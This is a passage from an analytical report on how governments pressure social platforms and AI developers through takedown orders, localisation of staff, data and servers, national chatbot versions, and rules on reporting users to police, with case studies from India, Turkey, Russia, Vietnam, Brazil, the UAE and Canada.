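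The number of demands also rose, from 550 in the six months before the sale to more than 970 in the six months after, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's Twitter is helping governments shut their citizens up*. The additional demands may have come from different countries or been better drafted. Rest of World had no second platform as a control. Musk also dismissed about half the staff within weeks, so Twitter may have complied more because it had fewer people to argue with officials, regardless of his views on free speech.

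X's own later figures cover far more requests and also show compliance rising. Twitter acted on 51% of removal demands in the second half of 2021. X acted on 71% in the first half of 2024, Quartz reported, and on 82% in the second. The mix of countries can't explain the rise, since the rate for Japan alone went from 44% in late 2021 to 84% in late 2024. Between the first and second halves of 2024, the rate rose from 73% to 90% for South Korea, from 80% to 90% for the European Union, and from 68% to 86% for Turkey. The first-half figures for South Korea and the European Union come from Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey ranks second globally in requests for content removal from X*, and the one for Turkey comes from The Washington Times (2024).

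However, Quartz puts the rate at roughly 30% in the years before 2021, so compliance was already rising before the sale. X may also have changed how it counts. The data support a substantial rise after the sale but not an estimate of how much the sale caused. They give no support to the idea that an owner who campaigns for free speech will refuse more orders.

### India's rules and the Sahyog portal

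Twitter complied with only 20% of India's requests in late 2021. By May 2025 it was withholding thousands of accounts there on orders it publicly disagreed with. Between those dates, India's government made it more dangerous to refuse orders and easier to send them.

Indian law gives officials two ways to get content removed. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government order a platform to block content on grounds such as national security and public order. A committee examines each request, the orders are confidential, and an employee of a company that disobeys can face up to seven years in prison. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what users post, but under clause 79(3)(b) a platform loses that protection if it fails to remove unlawful material after the government notifies it. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld Section 69A, partly because of its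 safeguards, and limited clause 79(3)(b) to court orders and government notices based on the constitution's permitted grounds for restricting speech.

India's IT Rules of 2021 gave platforms 36 hours to act on a court order or a government notice. Platforms with more than five million registered users also had to appoint compliance staff living in the country and publish a monthly report on users' complaints. A platform that broke the rules risked losing its immunity from liability for users' posts, and the government used that threat to put pressure on Twitter that summer.

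In October 2024 India's Home Ministry opened Sahyog ("cooperation" in Hindi), a portal run by its Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre. Central agencies and police forces across the country can use it to send platforms notices under clause 79(3)(b) without going through the committee that examines blocking requests under Section 69A.

X sued in the Karnataka High Court in March 2025. It argued that clause 79(3)(b) only states when a platform loses its immunity and gives nobody the power to order a removal. X therefore saw Sahyog as a second blocking system without the safeguards that had persuaded the Supreme Court to accept the first. The government replied that platforms have no right to immunity while they host unlawful material, and that fast-moving online harms need a fast channel.

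Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case on 24 September 2025. He held that the constitutional right to free speech belongs to citizens, so X, a foreign company, could not claim it. He also held that the 2015 judgment concerned earlier rules and did not apply to the 2021 rules, and he said Sahyog served the public good. X said it would appeal, warning that the decision would let huge numbers of police officers issue arbitrary orders.

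Under the first of these findings, a company like X can't rely on the right to free speech when it receives a takedown notice. The people whose posts disappear do have that right, but they may never see the notice. The same reasoning would apply to an American AI developer that received an Indian order about its model's answers.

The government then tightened the procedure. From November 2025 only senior officials could send such notices, and police officers had to hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general. Each notice had to state its legal basis and identify the specific material, and a top civil servant had to review the notices every month. In February 2026 the government cut the time platforms had to obey an order from 36 hours to three. It also gave them two hours, instead of 24, to remove intimate images after a complaint from the person shown, and required labels on AI-generated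 material.

A three-hour deadline makes it very hard for Meta to complete its legal review and then its human rights review. Under the earlier decision rule, the deadline raises the risk of every refusal, because a company that takes time to consider an order may already have broken the law. The least risky policy is to comply first and review the order afterward. The EU's one-hour deadline is shorter but covers only terrorist content.

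Meta reported restricting more than 9,000 items in India in the second half of 2025, before the new deadline, on directions from two ministries and the Cybercrime Coordination Centre. The grounds ranged from fraud to defamation and religious extremism. It restricted more than 22,000 others under court orders, passed on by the police, against AI-generated content about local politicians, according to Meta's *India*. Courts are supposed to check official demands, but here their orders led to more than twice as many restrictions as the directions from the ministries and the Centre. The AI-generated items no doubt included malicious fakes and may have included satire.

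### A home state's request

The United States has no equivalent of Section 69A, and the First Amendment would stop most orders to remove lawful speech. But in October 2025 the government got two removals simply by asking.

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, and alerted other users nearby. Officials said it put agents in danger. Their case grew stronger after a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas that September and the FBI said he had looked into apps that track agents. On 2 October, Attorney General Pam Bondi said that the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, and that Apple had done so. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. It also removed similar apps. The developer, Joshua Aaron, compared his app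 to navigation services that let drivers report police speed traps. He later sued federal officials.

Less than two weeks later Bondi announced that Facebook had removed a large group after contact from the Justice Department. Members had used it to share sightings of ICE agents around Chicago. Meta said the group had broken its policy against coordinated harm.

Neither company cited a law that the app or the group had broken. Both applied their own rules, so the removals avoided legal review. Geoblocking did not help users here either, because the people the app and the group served were in the United States. The Justice Department was also suing Apple for illegal monopoly at the time. No public evidence connects that case with ICEBlock, but a company being sued by the department has reasons to stay on good terms with it.

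By Meta's method, the removal of the Chicago group would not count as a government restriction. The public knows that officials were involved because Bondi said so, and she had a political interest in taking credit. Meta might have removed the group without her. If she had kept quiet, the removal would have looked like routine moderation.

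## Localisation of staff, data and products

The US Justice Department could get an app and a Facebook group removed by asking, partly because Apple and Meta have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States. A host state often has to bring a foreign company within its reach first, and localisation does this by putting something in the country that the state can act against. Police can arrest employees, telecoms companies can disconnect servers, and courts can freeze bank accounts or stop local businesses from buying advertisements. Officials can serve orders on a legal representative and hold the representative liable when the company ignores them.

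Brazil used the simplest of these methods in 2016. Its police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, for refusing to hand over data from WhatsApp, which Facebook owned. He spent 24 hours in jail, according to CEPA, an American foreign policy institute.

### Turkey's demand for a representative

In July 2020 Turkey passed a law requiring every foreign social platform with more than a million daily visits from the country to appoint a local representative. If a platform chose a person and not a company, that person had to be a Turkish citizen living in Turkey. İFÖD's *Social Network Providers, Representatives and the Legal Framework* sets out the sanctions for refusing and what happened at each step:

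| Sanction | Date | Platforms that gave in before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 10 million lira | 4 November 2020 | None of those fined |
| Second fine, of 30 million lira | 11 December 2020 | YouTube, TikTok, Dailymotion, LinkedIn, Facebook and Instagram |
| Ban on new advertising | 19 January 2021 | Twitter and Pinterest |
| Bandwidth cut by 50%, then by up to 90% | Possible from April and May 2021 | Turkey never took this step |

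The fines totalled about $5.4 million per platform, which was small for companies of this size, and a platform that gave in had to pay only a quarter. The advertising ban was a more serious threat, and Facebook gave in the day before it took effect. The ban was also easy for the government to impose, because it cut the platforms' income but left the service running, and so angered far fewer people than a block would have. In the earlier decision rule, p was high even though L was moderate.

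Twitter held out for two months under the ban. It then said it would set up a Turkish company to keep its service available, according to Daily Sabah's *Twitter to appoint representative in Turkey* (2021). The threat of throttling, or deliberately slowing a service, may have influenced that decision, since Turkey could have started it within weeks. The government never throttled anyone under this law, but it does slow platforms at politically sensitive times, according to Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups.

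The law punished a platform much more harshly for having no representative than for ignoring a takedown order, as ARTICLE 19 and Human Rights Watch pointed out. That makes sense if the government was thinking ahead, because a representative makes every later order easier to enforce. Amnesty International (2021) warned that representatives could face large fines or criminal penalties if a platform failed to carry out a court order within 24 hours.

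From 2022 Turkey held platforms that missed the 24-hour deadline directly liable for the damage, and nobody had to sue the author of the post first. Since 2023 the largest platforms have also had to own a Turkish company that has at least 100 million lira in capital and accepts full legal and financial responsibility.

Turkish authorities detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on 19 March 2025, and protests followed. Courts ordered blocks on more than 700 X accounts, and X geoblocked hundreds of them in Turkey, including the mayor's, which had 9.7 million followers. It is hard to say how much X's compliance depended on its having a Turkish company, because Turkey could have throttled the platform even without one. A local company makes refusal more expensive, but Meta, which also has one in Turkey, accepted fines rather than carry out some of the orders about the protests.

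### Russia's threats to employees

Companies find it much harder to accept a penalty when it falls on one of their employees. Before Russia's parliamentary elections in September 2021, allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny offered an app that recommended the candidates most likely to beat the ruling party. Russian courts had banned online references to this "smart voting" scheme. Bailiffs visited Google's Moscow office, and the head of a parliamentary committee said that Apple's and Google's staff could face criminal charges.

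Agents then went to the Moscow homes of an Apple executive and a Google executive and gave them 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison. Google moved its executive to a hotel under a false name, but the agents came to the room and repeated the deadline. AppleInsider's *Russian agents threatened Apple and Google employees over protest vote apps* summarises The Washington Post's reporting of these details. The app disappeared from both stores within hours.

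Apple and Google removed the opposition voting app only in Russia, on 17 September, the first day of voting (Meyer, 2021, *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*). Geoblocking usually limits the harm of a concession, but here it hardly helped, because the only people who needed the app were voters in Russia. The deadline also left the companies no time to appeal.

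Russia wanted to keep this kind of leverage. In 2021 it ordered 13 of the world's largest technology companies to keep employees in the country and fined companies a total of $120 million for defying its censors, according to Miller and Menn (2022) in *Putin's prewar moves against U.S. tech giants laid groundwork for crackdown*.

The next year, Google showed how a company can escape this kind of pressure. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a court froze the main bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, and bailiffs took money from it. Google moved its remaining staff abroad, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. Search, YouTube and Gmail stayed available to Russians, Data Center Dynamics reported. Google had already stopped selling advertisements in Russia that March, so it had little local income left to protect. Russia could still block or slow Google's services, but it could no longer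 threaten employees there.

### Vietnam's disconnected servers

Vietnam gained leverage over Facebook from cache servers that the company had installed in the country only to make its service faster. These servers hold temporary copies of popular content near the people who view it, so that photos and videos don't have to cross an ocean each time. Facebook said it stored no user data in Vietnam, although a 2019 cybersecurity law required foreign companies to store data and open offices there.

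In mid-February 2020, state-owned telecoms companies in Vietnam took Facebook's local servers offline. Facebook, Messenger and Instagram slowed down, and Facebook's site was sometimes unusable. State media said undersea cable maintenance was the cause. Voice of America's *Facebook Agreed to Censor Posts After Vietnam Slowed Traffic, say Sources* quotes two people at the company who said that Facebook agreed about seven weeks later to restrict "significantly more content", and that the servers then came back online. Facebook confirmed that it had reluctantly agreed to restrict content the government considered illegal.

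The servers were probably worth very little to Facebook, but it stood to lose the attention of more than 65 million users in a country where advertisers spent about $550 million online in 2018, 70% of it with Facebook and Google. The slowdown also hurt Vietnam, because Facebook's traffic overloaded the international cables and internet use in general began to slow (Human Rights Watch, 2020). The government continued the slowdown anyway in the early weeks of the pandemic, when many people needed the internet more than usual.

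Human Rights Watch predicted that Vietnam would demand more and that other governments would learn from its success. The decision rule includes this cost of precedent as K. Vietnam has continued to make demands, though Meta met only part of the August 2026 order. In 2020, one of the Facebook employees said the company wouldn't agree to every request, which seems to have been true.

### X leaves Brazil and comes back

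X tried to escape local orders by removing its staff. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered it to block accounts as part of an investigation into attacks on democracy and political disinformation. Elon Musk called the orders censorship. In mid-August X closed its Brazilian office and did not name a representative, although Brazilian law required one. Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the platform on 30 August, and a five-member panel of the court unanimously backed him.

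His order set three conditions for lifting the suspension, which another justice, Zanin (2024), quotes in an opinion. X had to obey the court's outstanding orders, pay its fines and name a representative. Anyone who used a VPN or a similar tool to reach X risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day.

Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Musk controls, and had 18.35 million reais transferred from the frozen X and Starlink accounts to the treasury, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). X had removed its staff from Brazil, but Starlink still had property there.

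X gave in within about six weeks. It blocked the accounts, appointed a lawyer as its representative and paid the fines. EFF (2024), an American digital rights group, put the fines at 28.6 million reais, or about $5.2 million. The court let X return on 8 October. Brazil was X's sixth-largest market, with about 21.5 million users, and many of them had moved to Bluesky and Meta's Threads during the suspension, according to Interaksyon's *Musk’s X gets OK to resume service in Brazil* (2024). The fines were again small compared with the threat of losing those users permanently.

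Closing an office protects employees but not revenue. Google could leave Russia because it had stopped earning money there, whereas X still wanted the Brazilian market.

### Apple's Chinese data

Apple's concession in China gave the state more direct access to users' data. In February 2018 Apple moved the iCloud accounts of its users in mainland China, which store their photos, documents and phone backups, to a company owned by the provincial government of Guizhou. Apple did this to comply with Chinese law, which requires companies to store such data in the country and use a Chinese partner to run the service.

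Apple also began to keep the encryption keys for those accounts in China. This meant that Chinese police could use Chinese law to get the contents of an account, instead of having to go through the American legal system. Apple said it had argued against the requirement, still controlled the keys itself and had built no back door. But Apple's control of the keys offers limited protection if a Chinese order can compel it to use them.

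A state that relies on threats to staff and servers must make them succeed each time it wants something. Once the data and encryption keys are in the country, officials can use an ordinary legal process whenever they want an account's contents, and individual requests may attract no attention.

### Where AI systems keep their data

A chatbot company holds data similar to a social platform's, and some of it is more intimate because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post. "Data residency" is the industry's name for a promise to keep a customer's data in a particular country. The promise can cover inference, the computing that produces each answer, as well as storage. If it covers only storage, a conversation may still leave the country every time the model replies.

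OpenAI offers local inference in the United Arab Emirates. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a government project that uses OpenAI's models to help officials check applications for permits and certificates, starting with food imports. The models run in data centres inside the UAE, and officials make the final decisions.

Storing a government's own files locally is sensible. For citizens' private conversations, the effect depends on whom the citizens fear. Local storage makes the data easier for local police to reach, which is why Amnesty International objected to the same requirement in Turkey. It also doesn't necessarily keep the data from the company's home government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that American companies control even if it is stored abroad.

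### Data centres as hostages

Under the obsolescing bargain, a host state's power over a company grows once the company has built something it can't take away. How much power an AI data centre gives the state over the AI developer depends on who paid for the building, though the World Bank treats such centres as a clear example of the bargain.

Suppose a data centre costs 10 billion to build and equip. If the host government seizes it, a developer that owns it loses most of that sum. A developer that rents the same capacity for 2 billion a year, and can replace it for 2.5 billion a year, loses half a billion a year plus the cost of the disruption, and the landlord bears the rest of the loss. But when chips are scarce, the developer may not find a replacement at any price, so renting protects it much less.

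OpenAI's landlord in the UAE, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, is close to the government. G42 is building a one-gigawatt campus there as part of Stargate, the data centre programme led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If the government seized the campus, it would be taking over a project in which its own side had invested heavily. OpenAI would lose computing capacity and customers, and possibly money, depending on how the partners have shared the costs.

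A host country can make a data centre useless without seizing it. A data centre in Finland owned by the Russian company Yandex lost its electricity supply in 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics, although neither the United States nor the EU had imposed sanctions on Yandex at the time.

Slowing a company's local servers, as Vietnam did to Facebook, should work less well against a chatbot. A text answer is tiny compared with a video, and users will barely notice that it came from another continent, so a developer whose local servers go offline can often serve the country from abroad. Data residency rules remove that option. If a ministry's contract or the law requires inference inside the country, a developer that loses its local servers also loses those customers.

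Running a model locally also creates a risk that platforms never faced. A server that runs a model has to hold its weights, so someone with physical control of the server could try to copy the product itself, whereas Facebook's cache servers held copies of posts. Encryption can make copying the weights very difficult, and a stolen model would fall behind newer ones within months. But the theft would be irreversible, and the developer's home state would probably regard it as a security matter, so the developer has good reason to keep its best models out of countries it doesn't trust.

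Governments can also put pressure on a developer through its other businesses, as the freezing of Starlink's accounts showed. Google sells advertising and runs offices in many countries, so a government unhappy with its Gemini models could act against those instead. A company that only sells a chatbot over the internet has far fewer operations to target.

In the UAE, the state probably gets more leverage from money than from buildings. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. By February 2026 Sam Altman was seeking another $50 billion, and Abu Dhabi was again a likely source (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). In November Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi while raising a very large new round with help from Middle Eastern investors. Under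 one, the state oil company will use OpenAI's software for coordinating AI agents (Al-Monitor, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push*). Another is a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to bring OpenAI's models to the country's government, businesses and schools.

An investor can influence a company without threatening it, because the company knows it may want more money next year. But there is no public evidence that the UAE has made its investment conditional on how OpenAI's models behave.

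### National versions of ChatGPT

Albergotti reported in February 2026 that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still unsettled. OpenAI adjusts an existing model with further training because training a new one would cost too much. The cost of the concession, C in the decision rule, is therefore modest.

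The global ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE. OpenAI planned to withhold content that Emirati law prohibited and tell the user why.

OpenAI set out its policy the same day, in OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It is working on national adaptations through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, and it was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Its commitments differ according to the product:

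| Where the commitment applies | What may change | What OpenAI says will not change |
|---|---|---|
| Every use of its models, including national versions | Language, accent, cultural references, compliance with local law | It won't allow severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, or use of its models for manipulation or to erode civic participation. It will safeguard privacy. |
| Products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT | Language and tone. It may omit or add content because of local law. | The substance and balance of facts. It will label each omission and addition in the answer, and keep safety-critical information accessible. |

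The commitments in the first row are the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 and can change it again without anyone else's consent.

The UAE version seems to fall outside the second row. It is meant for government use, not consumers, so the promise of balanced facts may not cover it. The same limit applies to a related promise from March 2026, in which OpenAI said it would never use system messages (its standing instructions to the model) to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The red lines alone would forbid a chatbot that presents the monarchy's view of politics to civil servants only if OpenAI regarded that as manipulation or as harm to civic participation, and the text leaves plenty of room for disagreement about whether it is.

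Even for consumers, the policy is hard to follow fully, because a chatbot that is legally forbidden to mention a fact will give a less complete answer, whatever its tone. OpenAI's solution is to label the answer with the type of information missing and the reason. This is better than a silent omission, and it resembles the notices platforms send when they geoblock a post. But in some countries Meta's notices already leave out which authority made the request. A government that dislikes being named could forbid OpenAI's labels in the same way, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it would then leave the market.

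Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, because models are unpredictable, users can trick them into ignoring restrictions, and people in strict countries can run open models on their own machines. These are good reasons to doubt that a state can keep all its citizens from an idea, but they matter less for a version of a model that officials use at work, where the government chooses the software and few people have any reason to get around its restrictions.

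### The case for localisation

Governments have good arguments for wanting foreign companies within reach. Laws can't protect people if nobody can enforce them, and a company without a local presence can ignore a court order to stop a fraud as easily as one to silence a critic. Brazil's communications minister called X's return a victory because it showed that Brazil's laws "should be respected, by whomever it may be". Vietnam's foreign ministry made a similar argument and added that companies should pay their taxes, according to Oman Observer's *Vietnam says Facebook should adhere by local laws* (2020).

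Brazil acted more openly than Vietnam, though. Its court issued many of its orders to block accounts under seal, which was one of X's main complaints. But it announced the suspension publicly, a panel of judges reviewed that decision, and X knew what it had to do to return. In Vietnam, telecoms companies disconnected the servers while state media attributed the disruption to cable problems.

Local representatives can also help ordinary users. Turkey's law requires platforms to answer complaints about privacy and personal rights within 48 hours, in Turkish, which is a significant benefit to someone whose private pictures are online. Platforms have been less diligent about this duty than about following government orders. İFÖD found that X, which geoblocked hundreds of accounts after the mayor's detention, had not created the complaint form that the law requires.

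For AI, the reasons for national versions go beyond law enforcement. Few countries can train a frontier model, and many want one that speaks their language well, knows their school curriculum and doesn't treat American customs as normal. OpenAI says governments regularly ask it for this. Without a national version, a small country often has to accept whatever a foreign company decided for everyone. Estonia's pilot and the UAE project both use similar technology to meet that need, but the UAE also hopes to influence the model's politics.

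## Reporting users and controlling accounts

Governments want companies within reach partly to learn who the companies' users are and what those users wrote. The police can get this information with a legal demand, such as a subpoena or a search warrant. A company can also report a user on its own initiative if its staff think the person is dangerous. Companies decide who may hold an account and whether they have to prove their age or identity.

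These acts differ mainly in who makes the decision. A judge has to approve a search warrant. When a company reports a user unprompted, its employees decide, using criteria the company wrote and can change. Rules about accounts apply to all users, the vast majority of whom nobody suspects of anything.

### Telegram after its founder's arrest

Police forces complained for years that Telegram, a messaging app based in Dubai, wouldn't help them. The French authorities arrested its founder and chief executive, Pavel Durov, on 24 August 2024 and charged him with enabling drug trafficking and child abuse on the platform. About a month later he announced that Telegram would give the authorities users' IP addresses and phone numbers in response to valid legal requests, Fortune (2024) reported. An IP address identifies an internet connection, which the police can often trace to a household. Durov said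 he had changed Telegram's terms to deter criminals.

Telegram met 14 requests for user data from the United States in the first nine months of 2024, affecting 108 users. By the end of the year the total was 900 requests and 2,253 users, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users* (2025), so Telegram met 886 requests in the last three months. In France, it disclosed data on 54 users in the first half of the year and 1,386 in the last quarter, according to Gizmodo's *After Founder's Arrest, Telegram Began Sharing Info on Thousands More Users* (2025).

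France made the arrest, but American police benefited from it without threatening anyone. In the decision rule, this is K, the cost of precedent. Telegram's figures measure it unusually clearly, but they cover only the requests that Telegram met, and police forces probably sent more once they heard that it would answer.

Telegram's compliance with Indian requests depended less on Durov's arrest. According to figures he gave 404 Media, the company met between 2,151 and 2,461 of them in each of the first three quarters of 2024. Durov called India Telegram's largest market, so this fits the prediction that companies yield more to states whose markets matter to them. Even so, the number jumped to 7,649 in the fourth quarter.

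### Laws that require reports

Germany tried to make platforms report users without being asked. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts quickly. From February 2022 an amendment also required them to send some of those posts, including threats and incitement to hatred, to the federal criminal police, along with the author's IP address. Google and Meta sued, and in March 2022 an administrative court in Cologne held in interim proceedings that Germany could not impose this duty on them, because their European headquarters were in Ireland and EU law left their regulation mainly to Ireland. Germany repealed most of the act in 2024, when it adapted its law to the EU's Digital Services Act.

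Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is narrower. It requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty doesn't cover most hate speech. The act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users, so companies don't have to search for such information.

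It is unclear how far Article 18 covers chatbots, because legislators wrote it for services that store what users post. Anthropic (2026) publishes reports under the act only for certain features of its Claude chatbot. If the article covers private chats, its threshold for telling the police is lower than the one OpenAI set for itself in the case that follows.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible policy violations. Employees reviewed the account and banned the user for misusing ChatGPT "in furtherance of violent activities". They considered telling the police but decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026) explained to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. On 10 February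 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

Four ministers met OpenAI's executives in Ottawa on 24 February. Solomon said the ministers were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", and Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In her letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, since a user may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, the means and the timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the June 2025 account.

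OpenAI had changed the criteria before the ministers' threat, but she did not promise in her letter to apply them to accounts it had already banned. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to those accounts as soon as it adopted them, it might have reported Van Rootselaar before the attack.

After his call with Sam Altman on 4 March, Solomon announced a review of old cases. This may be the most valuable promise the ministers obtained, though OpenAI's spokesperson didn't confirm it. Altman also agreed to provide a report on how OpenAI finds high-risk users and repeat offenders, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). Solomon planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine the report.

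OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company now handles cases. Automated tools scan what users write and how they behave. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversations in context and can ban the user, dismiss the case or pass it on. Staff investigate a small share of cases further, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on the hard ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It may have too few reviewers, since Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up.

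On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no earlier quarter for comparison, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests. OpenAI also didn't commit to including any of these in the new report.

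OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is reasonable, because someone who reads only the man's messages can't tell whether the chatbot was playing along with a fantasy or trying to talk him out of a plan.

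Another OpenAI referral to the FBI led to a conviction. In March, a 25-year-old in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a car park. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a report on a South Korean news site.

Both reports went through the United States, OpenAI's home country. OpenAI can now report directly to its contact at the RCMP, Canada's federal police, which saves time when someone is in danger. The FBI also no longer has to decide whether to pass a report on, which matters more for countries whose police it might hesitate to help.

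### How low to set the threshold

The ministers base their case on public safety. Solomon said the tragedy "demands answers and stronger safeguards", and he didn't expect a legal duty to report users to stifle innovation. OpenAI had already judged Van Rootselaar too dangerous to use a chatbot, and the police could have acted on that information.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that lower reporting thresholds would be a mistake. They would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, he says, and could expose harmless people to police investigations. The same standard would presumably apply to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to nearly everything people write. Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their reports to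 the authorities. If the published standards turned out to be too strict, the government could write uniform ones.

A rough calculation supports his worry about harmless people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). Suppose that 800 of them are planning serious violence, and that an automated system catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. It flags 720 dangerous people and about 80,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then recognise every real threat and dismiss 99% of the false alarms, the police receive about 1,520 reports, just over half of them about harmless people. Every input except the number of users is invented, but attackers are so rare that looser criteria will usually add more reports about harmless people than about dangerous ones.

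Geist's comparison with email is weaker. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them. But OpenAI already scans chats, so the dispute is mostly about what it should do with what it finds. The Canadian commentator Amber Mac also objects that chatbots differ from email because companies design them to be agreeable and persuasive.

His strongest point is that Solomon had to summon executives to Ottawa to find out what OpenAI's standard was. The October announcement only partly meets his demand for transparency, because OpenAI will choose which figures to publish.

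Lawsuits push companies towards reporting more people. Several victims' families have sued OpenAI in federal court in California, and the Government of British Columbia has hired lawyers in California and Vancouver to pursue the company for not notifying the police. A company that reports a harmless user faces much less risk, because the user may never learn who sent the police or may be unable to afford a lawsuit.

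### Legal demands for chats

OpenAI applies stricter rules when the police ask for data. American investigators can get a user's name, email address and payment details with a subpoena, but they need a warrant or its equivalent for the chats (OpenAI 2026). The demand must clearly identify the account. OpenAI tells the user before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances. Some foreign authorities can use their own country's legal process if disclosure is consistent with American law and human rights norms. Others have to go through their government and an American court, which can take months. Stanford CIS argued in March 2026 that prompts and answers count as "contents" of communications, the category that American privacy law protects most strongly.

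The table shows how many government requests the two companies have reported, with the number they met in brackets where available. It leaves out American national security demands, which companies may legally report only in broad ranges.

| Company and period | Account details | Chats and files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
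| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's total was 71 in the second half of 2024. By the first half of 2026 it was 794, about eleven times as many, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Both numbers are small for a service of this size, given that Telegram met 7,649 requests from India alone in three months. Anthropic refused most requests for account details, but it received too few for the rate to mean much. OpenAI refused nine of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025.

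American law lets a company give chats to the police without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI rarely accepted the police's word that such an emergency existed, yet it now acts on its own judgement hundreds of times a year. Requests for chats averaged about 73 a quarter in the first half of 2026. If most of the 200 referrals include some of the conversation, as the Brazilian one did, OpenAI now volunteers chats to the police more than twice as often as they request them. No judge reviews those disclosures beforehand, so a government that persuades the company to lower its threshold for referrals can obtain chats for which it could not have got a warrant.

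Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. American law requires companies to report this material when they find it, but not to search for it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic sent 15,079, mostly after matching files against digital fingerprints of known images. Few people object to these reports, partly because the material itself is illegal, so reviewers don't have to guess what a user intends to do.

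### Searches that start from a prompt

In a reverse search, the police give a company a clue and ask which users match it, instead of requesting a known suspect's records as they usually do. The clue can be a place and time, as in a geofence warrant, or a phrase typed into a search engine. Google received about 9,000 geofence requests in 2019, and by 2021 they made up more than a quarter of the U.S. warrants it received, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (Ohm, 2026) compares these searches to dragnets and argues for legal limits.

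Investigators can also start from a prompt and demand the identity of the user who entered it. In the first known case, an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations was chatting with the anonymous administrator of several child abuse websites. The man said he used ChatGPT and quoted some of his prompts and its answers, including a poem about the song "YMCA" in the style of Donald Trump, according to Red Hot Cyber. The agency obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify whoever had entered the prompts and to hand over other conversations and payment details. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, but investigators seem to have identified their suspect from details he had given the agent.

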